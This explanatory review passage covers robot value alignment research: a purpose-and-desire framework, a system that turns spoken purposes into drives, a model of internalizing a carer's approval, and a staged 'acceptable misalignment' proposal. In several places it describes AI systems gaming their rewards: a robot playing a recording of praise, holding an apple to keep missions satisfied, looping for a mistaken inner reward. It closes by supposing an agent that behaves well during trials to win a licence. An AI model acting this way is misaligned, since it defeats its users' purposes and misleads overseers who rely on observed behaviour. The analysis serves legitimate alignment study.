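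**Matching desires to purposes.** The robot cannot observe what its user wants, so it has to learn its mission from evidence. Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a scenario in which the user says "well done" when the robot succeeds. The robot might correctly conclude that the user wants fruit in a container, but it might also come to want the words themselves, which it could get by playing a recording. The framework defines a correct match between the robot's desires and the user's purposes but does not provide a reliable way to reach one.

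The user and the robot perceive the same kitchen through different senses. If the robot's camera cannot distinguish plastic apples from real ones, a bowl of plastic apples will satisfy the robot's goal but not the user's. In this framework, the user and the robot are aligned when the same states of the world satisfy the user's purpose and the robot's desire.

**Settling conflicts.** Suppose the robot also has a need for company and a need for energy. Being beside a smiling person has a utility of 1. Touching the charger has a utility of 1 minus the battery level, or 0.7 when the battery is at 30%. The robot multiplies each utility by a priority, which can change with the time of day. This table uses illustrative priorities of 0.8 for company and 0.2 for energy by day, and the reverse at night.

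| Situation | Value of visiting the person | Value of recharging | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, battery at 30% | 0.80 | 0.14 | Visits |
| Night, battery at 30% | 0.20 | 0.56 | Recharges |
| Day, battery at 2% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Visits, and may run flat |

The last row shows the weakness of weighing desires against each other, since the robot won't go to its charger during the day however low its battery gets. The framework also allows a strict ranking, in which the robot must fully satisfy some desires before others have any influence. This suits desires such as not hurting people, but it can paralyse a robot if the top desire cannot be fully satisfied. For example, a robot that had to eliminate every risk of bumping into someone might never leave its charger.

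Baldassarre and colleagues recommend changing the priorities rather than the utilities when circumstances change. If children come to stay, for example, the user could raise the priority of safety without redefining what counts as safe. This lets the user keep some authority, although the designers still decide which needs to build in.

The framework consists of definitions and imagined scenarios, with no experiments. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the PILLAR-Robots project planned to build and validate demonstrators of purposeful robots.

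### From spoken purposes to drives

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, have since built and tested a system for part of this task. It turns a purpose stated in ordinary language into missions for a robot, and then into *drives*, which are numbers that represent how urgent each mission is. A drive should be zero when the robot has accomplished the mission, and higher the further the robot is from accomplishing it.

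1. The user says what they want and can also show a picture of the result.
2. A language model asks questions and restates the purpose until the user confirms that it is right.
3. A language model splits the purpose into missions and gives each a weight.
4. Another language model writes a formula for each mission's drive.
5. The robot's existing motivational system uses the drives to choose actions and to learn.

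The robot also has a built-in need to ask for clarification, and the user decides when it has understood. Dewey's value learner, by contrast, would ask a question only when it expected the answer to be worth the delay.

In one example, the user wants a red apple on the right side of a table and a green one on the left. The drive for moving the red apple is

drive = max(0, 0.5 − x)

Here x is the apple's position across the table, and 0.5 is the middle. At 0.2, on the left, the drive is 0.3. It falls to zero when the apple reaches the middle. The system produced four missions:

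| Mission | Weight | When the drive is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 | The gripper is holding something and is at the red apple's position |
| Red apple on the right | 0.4 | The red apple is past the middle, on the right |
| Green apple in hand | 0.6 | The gripper is holding something and is at the green apple's position |
| Green apple on the left | 0.8 | The green apple is past the middle, on the left |

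An expert could inspect and correct these formulas before the robot moved, which is an advantage over a reward hidden in a large neural network. But the list treats holding an apple as an end in itself, when the user only wants the apples in their places. A robot that carried the green apple to the left would satisfy both green missions if it kept hold of the apple, but only one if it let go. Unless the wider system ends the task at that point, the robot has an incentive to keep holding the apple. Marklund and colleagues warned about this mistake of treating means as ends.

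The researchers tested the language part on three tasks: arranging apples, sorting cylinders into baskets and stacking cylinders by size. They wrote 15 vague requests for each, such as "Sort the cylinders on the table", to imitate non-experts. They then used cosine similarity to measure how close in meaning the system's final description of the task was to an ideal one, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated.

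The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Pictures helped when the system could not ask questions, but not enough to make its descriptions reliable. When it could ask questions, the scores were consistently high, and pictures mostly saved time by shortening the dialogue from an average of 4.5 rounds to 3. Some conversations without a picture took as many as 11 rounds.

Similarity scores can miss an important error, since "put the red apple on the left" differs from "put the red apple on the right" by only one word. The expert's check of the missions and drives is therefore more informative. Missions were valid more often when the system had asked questions. The drives were mostly valid for sorting cylinders, but for stacking them the system failed in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues trace these failures mainly to descriptions that were still ambiguous. When they ran the last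 steps repeatedly, a clear description produced essentially the same drives each time, but an ambiguous description often produced different ones. A robot could use such differences as a signal to ask another question.

Finally, they gave a robot the purpose of putting a red cylinder in a box and pressing a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the practical minimum. It wandered far less than a robot that only sought novelty would be expected to. This is good evidence that the drives can direct a self-motivated robot in a simple task, but little evidence that they can do so for purposes such as "keep my father company", for which nobody knows how to write a formula that reaches zero at the right moment.

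### An agent that learns its carer's approval

People acquire most of their values without anyone writing them down. Children learn values from the praise and disapproval of the adults who look after them, and often keep acting on those values when the adults are gone. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) presents a simple model of how this could happen.

The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles and a green square. Each move forward carries a penalty of 0.045. While a carer is present, reaching the green square brings a reward of 0.4. The carer leaves after 6,000 episodes, and an ordinary learner soon stops going to the green square, because moving still carries a penalty and reaching the square no longer brings a reward.

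A second agent also trains a neural network to predict the carer's reward from the situation and the agent's action. Its reward is

reward = cost of moving + (carer's reward if the carer is present, otherwise the network's prediction)

This agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose carer had stayed, and it could also continue learning. In another test, the carer left after the agent had practised with one obstacle, and the agent then had to deal with five. The agent with the inner reward improved on its earlier policy and did about as well as one that still received the carer's reward, though ten runs per agent are too few to rule out a small difference. The inner reward helped because recognizing the green square is easier than working out how to reach it, so an agent that can still recognize the square in a new maze can teach itself the route.

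The researchers also tested a helping task. A boulder blocked another agent's path, and the carer rewarded the learner when the other agent reached its goal. After the carer left, the learner with the inner reward kept moving boulders out of the way in new mazes.

The method failed when the network had only a twelfth of the data to learn from. After the carer left, the agent reached the green square less and less often, but its inner reward kept rising, so it could not have discovered the problem by checking that reward. It had learned to move in loops that the network mistakenly rewarded.

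Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of further feedback is smaller than the burden on the carer. In their simulation, each doubling of the feedback cut the network's error to about a tenth. The benefit would be much harder to estimate for a machine that has to learn honesty or kindness, because nobody can list the new situations it will meet.

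The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. If the carer had praised it for moving the boulder, it would have learned to value moving boulders instead of helping. A more sophisticated learner would have to work out why the carer approved.

This inner reward is still behaviorist in Byrnes's sense, because the network takes in only the situation and the action. If the carer never noticed a certain kind of cheating, the network would learn to approve of it. The agent has a copy of the carer's approval but no way to judge whether that approval was right, so it does not endorse the carer's values in the way that Ryan and Deci's student came to endorse the value of her schoolwork.

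### Accepting some misalignment

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody will ever fully align an open-ended learning robot, and that designers should plan for what goes wrong. Their co-author Duro also worked on the purpose framework and the language system.

They consider two ways to achieve full alignment. One is to build a machine that is itself a moral agent. They doubt this is feasible, and add that such a machine might arrive at values different from ours. The other is to give a robot a set of values, which raises four problems.

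- Someone has to choose the values, and they cannot consult everybody.
- A short list leaves a lot open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- People's values change.
- Engineers may be unable to capture all the assumptions and exceptions that come with a value.

These are good reasons to expect mistakes from any robot that works among many people. They do not quite prove van Lier and colleagues' claim that full alignment is impossible, because a robot with a narrow job might do exactly what everyone affected wants. But the robots discussed here are supposed to learn things nobody anticipated, and for them the practical conclusion seems right.

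A playground can never be completely safe, but its designers can make sure that children fall onto soft ground from a low height. Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions under which the remaining risk from a robot is acceptable.

- The risk must be *limited*. This depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, and whether anyone can reverse it. A low probability does not make a catastrophe acceptable.
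- The risk must be *justified*. Even a small risk may be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or patients who had no say in accepting it.
- The assessment must be *modifiable*. Rising temperatures have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children, so a judgement that was once sound can become outdated.

They propose introducing robots in four stages, with the option to stop or go back. The examples here apply these stages to the household robot.

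| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System alignment | Developers make the robot reliable and its appearance true to its abilities | They remove decorative eyes that cannot see |
| Context alignment | Experts decide where the robot may work and in what role | They allow it to carry fruit but not medicines |
| Normative alignment | An organization tries out the robot and phases out unwanted behaviour | A museum café stops it from interrupting conversations |
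| Individual alignment | People use the robot at home, within limits set by the earlier trials | It learns where its owner keeps the fruit |

They compare robots with animals. People live safely with dogs without giving them human values, because people have a good idea of what a dog can and cannot do. People also require licences for some animals and remove dangerous ones. Similar rules could apply to robots.

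No one has tested the four stages on a robot. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages and whether the stages would work for systems based on language models, which have no body to limit what they can do. The researchers also set aside the possibility that a robot might choose its own final goals. The stages work only if a robot's behaviour in the museum is good evidence of how it will behave at home. An agent of the kind Byrnes describes might, unlike a dog, behave well for months in order to get a licence, and the museum staff would then see no unwanted behaviour to phase out.
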